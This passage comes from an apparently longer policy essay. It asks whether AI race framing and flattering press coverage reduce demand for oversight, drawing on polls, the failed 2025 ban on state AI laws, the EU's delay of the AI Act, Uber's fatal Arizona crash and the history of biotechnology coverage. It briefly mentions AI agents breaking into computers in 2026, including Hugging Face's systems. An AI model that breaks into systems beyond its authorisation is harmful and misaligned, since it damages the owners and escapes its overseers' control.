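Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards. The article about staying ahead of China made little difference to either answer. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent according to GovAI.

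This result is weaker evidence against the power of the race frame than it appears, because every respondent, including those who read no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared reactions to a race that everyone had just heard about. It also included no questions about checks on American developers.

Respondents' views on military investment had almost no correlation with their views on cooperation (−0.05), so they did not see the two as opposites.

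More recent polls suggest that people just as readily support both the AI race and regulation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a competitive race for dominance. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, only 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Yet most voters in the Change Research poll prioritized stricter rules, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

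A poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Rachyl Jones, 2026) also found guardrails more popular than technological leadership over China. A coalition of creative organisations that campaigns on AI commissioned the poll, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but the result agrees with the others. In the seven-country survey, support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so it is relatively strong in both of the countries supposedly racing each other.

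Framing AI as a race with China could matter more to politicians than to voters. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The attempt to bar state AI laws in 2025 suggests she was exaggerating.

### The ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, and musicians and child-safety groups worried about losing state protections. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

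The lopsided vote made opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. A compromise had collapsed the day before, and even Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. Still, the ban's supporters had failed to hold a majority by framing AI development as a race, even in a Congress that was friendly to the industry. An attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order, which didn't need a vote in Congress, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

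The ban would have removed the state laws without replacing them. There was a reasonable case against those laws, but it supported having one national law instead. A small developer may have to follow different definitions and produce different paperwork in each state, which a large company can afford more easily. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a broad AI law in 2024 while complaining about its likely effect on innovation, and the state's legislature postponed it in August 2025.

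### Europe's delay

The European Commission also changed course in 2025. In July it rejected a request from dozens of large European companies to pause the AI Act, but on 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, blames the delay partly on a belief that innovation is always good and regulation always hinders it. She thinks talk of a race between the United States, China and the EU strengthens this belief. The metaphor implies that one competitor will finish first, and it leaves out anything hard to count, such as whether a system is lawful. She also argues that large companies now produce so much of the research on AI that lawmakers depend on them for the knowledge they need to regulate it.

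Ruschemeier adds that geopolitical tension, shifting political majorities and economic trends also contributed. Her article contains the best argument for the delay. Companies were supposed to show that they complied with the Act by following technical standards, but the private bodies responsible for writing those standards missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. She finds it undemocratic that their failure could hold up a law, but it would have been odd to enforce the rules before companies had an agreed way to meet them.

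The cost of compliance is disputed. In 2021 the Commission estimated it at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, but a small company with no formal quality controls would have to spend far more to set them up.

Missing standards can't explain another part of the package, which would let developers process sensitive personal data, such as health records, to develop and operate AI systems. Ruschemeier notes that this exception could cover a system that makes deepfakes but not a conventional program used in medical research.

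The Omnibus affected independent oversight of frontier models less than one would expect from the arguments about it. It left in place the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its powers over those companies on schedule in August 2026. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, despite Europe's worry about falling behind.

The evidence that framing AI as a race lowers public demand for oversight is weak, and most of the polling suggests otherwise. More plausibly, the framing gives officials a respectable reason to do what companies are already asking for. In both the American and European cases, its influence cannot be separated from that of lobbying or of real problems with the rules.

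### No visible harm: self-driving cars in Arizona

Before anything has gone wrong, reporters who want to write about risk have no victim to interview and no investigator's report to quote, so admiring stories have little competition. Arizona's experience with self-driving cars covers the periods before and after a death.

In August 2015 Arizona Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. He also created an oversight committee, which met only twice. California had required permits for such testing since 2014, and in December 2016 it revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars that were driving themselves around San Francisco without one. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads" and mocked California's bureaucracy. Two months later Uber began carrying passengers in Tempe, and Ducey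 took the first ride.

Much of the coverage treated this as a contest between two states for business, a local version of the race frame. A less flattering New York Times article in November 2017 described how Arizona had attracted companies by having so few rules. The article had no obvious effect, and on 1 March 2018 Ducey issued another order that explicitly allowed cars with nobody at the wheel.

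On 18 March an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.

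Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. The motoring organisation AAA found that the share of American drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent that April. Reporters also began to publish details of Uber's testing before the crash. The New York Times obtained documents showing that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by its human operators, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles. The Guardian reported that Uber had been testing in Phoenix since August 2016, months before the public welcome.

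Those figures suggest that harm went unseen partly because of Arizona's own policy. California made companies publish how often a human had to take over, but Arizona did not. A sceptical reporter in Arizona in 2017 therefore had no such number to print, and even a legislator would have struggled to get evidence.

The death changed how Arizona treated one company far more than it changed the state's rules. Waymo kept operating and started a commercial service in the Phoenix suburbs that December. In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board named the state's insufficient oversight as one factor in the crash and recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a safety plan before testing. In 2021, the legislature wrote the governor's approach into law without requiring the state to approve such a plan. Prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability, and Vasquez pleaded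 guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Ducey had some reason for his policy. Human drivers kill about a thousand people a year on Arizona's roads, and if self-driving cars turned out safer, a state that tested them early could save lives. Waymo's better record also gave him grounds to treat the two companies differently. But he couldn't have known in 2016 which company was careful, because he had not asked for the information he needed to judge that.

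California is the counterexample, since it required permits and data when self-driving cars had not killed anyone on its roads. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the state suspended the company's permits within about three weeks and accused it of withholding part of the video. The permit system gave officials grounds to receive the video and permits they could suspend. The EU also proposed its AI Act long before AI agents were breaking into other people's computers.

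Visible harm clearly draws attention, as the break-ins of 2026 did. There is much less evidence that flattering coverage is more effective when no harm is visible. Ducey made his main decision before most of the coverage appeared, and he wanted the jobs whatever the newspapers wrote. Arizona supports the narrower conclusion that where nobody collects safety data, reporters are likely to find out about a problem only after an accident.

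### Few sources outside industry and government: biotechnology

When a subject is technical and nearly everyone who understands it works for a company or an agency, even a diligent reporter may hear only one side. American coverage of biotechnology is the best-documented example. In *Biotechnology and the American Media*, Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) studied the themes and tone of New York Times and Newsweek articles from 1970 to 1999 and which groups influenced them. Coverage was overwhelmingly positive and presented biotechnology mainly as scientific progress and an economic opportunity. The amount of coverage rose sharply with major scientific announcements and then collapsed. Ethics and controversy became prominent only in the late 1990s, during the debate over cloning.

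Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, looked more closely at crops and food, using all 767 relevant articles they found in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1978 and 2004. They connect the coverage with a 1986 decision by the Reagan administration, which feared that Congress might pass a special law. The administration divided responsibility for biotechnology among three existing agencies, created no new regulation, and told the agencies to judge the finished product rather than the process that made it.

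The two newspapers published 26 articles on plant biotechnology that year, or about one a month each. After 1987 the annual total fell below 20 for most of the next decade, while agencies approved a milk-boosting hormone for cows and the first genetically modified tomato. Nisbet and Huge argue that the limited coverage let scientists and industry keep decisions within the agencies, away from consumer and environmental groups.

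They also scored each theme in each article as 0 if absent, 1 if present and 2 if it led the story. The table shows when each theme's average score was highest.

| Theme | Highest average score | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and regulation | 1.48 | 1980–87 |
| Markets and competition | 1.21 | 1995–97 |
| Scientific uncertainty | 1.17 | 1980–87 |
| Public opinion | 0.67 | 1998–99 |
| Political conflict | 0.63 | 2003–04 |
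| Ethics | 0.38 | 2003–04 |

Scientific uncertainty was most prominent in the years around the 1986 decision, so readers of these newspapers saw doubts about the technology. Ethics, by contrast, averaged 0.02 in the same period. The uncertainty score also included articles that dismissed opponents' science, so it doesn't measure scepticism. Still, the score makes it hard to blame the decision on cheerful reporting. Coverage of one or two articles a month, about rules and science, looks more like neglect than celebration. This supports the rival claim that the amount of coverage matters most.

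Narrow sourcing doesn't fully determine what readers think. *Structuring public debate on biotechnology* (1994) used focus groups to study responses to newspaper stories and found that people made sense of the stories by comparing biotechnology with other developments, some of them unrelated. It still concluded that heavy reliance on institutional sources might be limiting public debate in an unhealthy way.

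The debate widened at the end of the 1990s. The cloned sheep Dolly brought ethics into it in 1997, although American interest in her barely extended to crops. In May 1999 a letter in Nature reported that monarch butterflies had died after eating pollen from modified corn, and large environmental groups took up the issue. European opposition and the protests at that year's trade talks in Seattle gave reporters sources outside companies and American agencies.

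The most instructive episode is the StarLink corn case of 2000. Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, suspected that StarLink, a variety approved only for animal feed, had got into human food. He and his allies had a laboratory test taco shells from Taco Bell, and it found traces of the corn. Bohlen then searched a newspaper database for a receptive reporter and chose Marc Kaufman of the Washington Post, who had no formal scientific training. Kaufman checked the claim with government scientists and published it on 18 September. Within days Kraft recalled the shells nationwide. The corn's developer later dismissed three executives and faced losses of around $100 million.

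This happened without reporters becoming more hostile, because somebody outside the industry produced their own evidence and brought it to a newspaper. Testing a frontier model is much harder than testing a taco shell, but an outside group with good enough access could do the same for AI.

StarLink is also the counter-example, since better sources and a record amount of coverage changed American regulation very little. Nisbet and Huge suggest this was partly because the story broke during a close presidential election and editors mostly assigned it to business and science reporters. The two newspapers published 155 articles on plant biotechnology in 2000, compared with 463 on faulty Firestone tyres and more than a thousand on the election. Representative Dennis Kucinich introduced bills for labelling and more testing year after year, and all of them failed.

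The regulators may also have been right about the food's safety. A large 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that genetically modified crops were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. That wouldn't settle who should own seeds or whether shoppers should be told which foods contain modified crops. American policy had excluded both questions from the start.

The evidence for this condition is suggestive at best. Biotechnology coverage was positive, its sources were narrow and regulation was light, but the administration's dislike of regulation could by itself explain the light regulation. AI reporters today have more critics to call than biotechnology reporters had in 1986, but they lack outside sources with evidence about unreleased models.

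### How the conditions combine

Each condition can strengthen the effect of another. Suppose a company announces that an internal board reviewed its new model for three months and approved it, but the board has never blocked a release. A reporter who can call an outside tester may learn this, while one with no such source can only describe the board, which makes the review look more credible than it is. In the Swiss experiment, credibility lowered support for regulation.

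A visible accident can remove several of the conditions that let celebratory coverage weaken demand for oversight. It shows that the company's safety measures were insufficient, and it gives reporters new sources, including victims, investigators and former employees who are now willing to talk. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, reporters could quote Hugging Face.

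The race frame differs because it can remain persuasive after an accident. Someone who accepts that a model is dangerous may still favor delaying oversight if they conclude that it would be even worse for China to have a better model. Trump combined the two frames at the signing of the White House accord.

These conditions can also counteract each other. A government that fears a foreign rival may readily inspect that rival's product, as the American evaluation of DeepSeek suggests. If a company wins praise for its safety measures, reporters have more reason to notice when it weakens them.

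### When a decision is already before a legislature

A small shift in opinion usually has no consequences. If celebratory coverage lowered support for oversight from 66 to 64 percent in a year when no bill was pending, hardly anyone would notice. But two points can decide a close vote. In the November 2020 Swiss referendum on companies' conduct abroad, 50.7 percent of voters said yes, and the proposal failed only because most cantons rejected it. If support had been one point lower, it would have lost the popular vote too.

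Such decisions also last for years. The American framework of 1986 still governed modified crops when StarLink corn was found in taco shells 14 years later, and the proposed ban on state AI laws would have run for ten years. Coverage that influences one of these decisions can affect oversight long after it is published.

A public fight in a legislature tends to weaken the conditions that let celebratory coverage reduce demand for oversight. Nisbet and Huge argue that when an issue moves from agencies to a political arena, more groups take part and editors hand the story to political reporters, who look for conflict. Those reporters call the opponents, so readers hear from people outside the industry. The danger is therefore greatest when a decision is near but few people have noticed it.

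The House vote on the ban on state AI laws came close to that. The budget bill containing it passed by 215 votes to 214, in the same week as Google's annual product event and on the day Anthropic released Claude 4. Coverage of the bill focused mostly on taxes and health care. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no. If she had, the bill would have failed, although its managers would probably have dropped the clause and tried again. Less than six weeks later, after governors, attorneys general and musicians had protested, only one senator voted to keep the ban.
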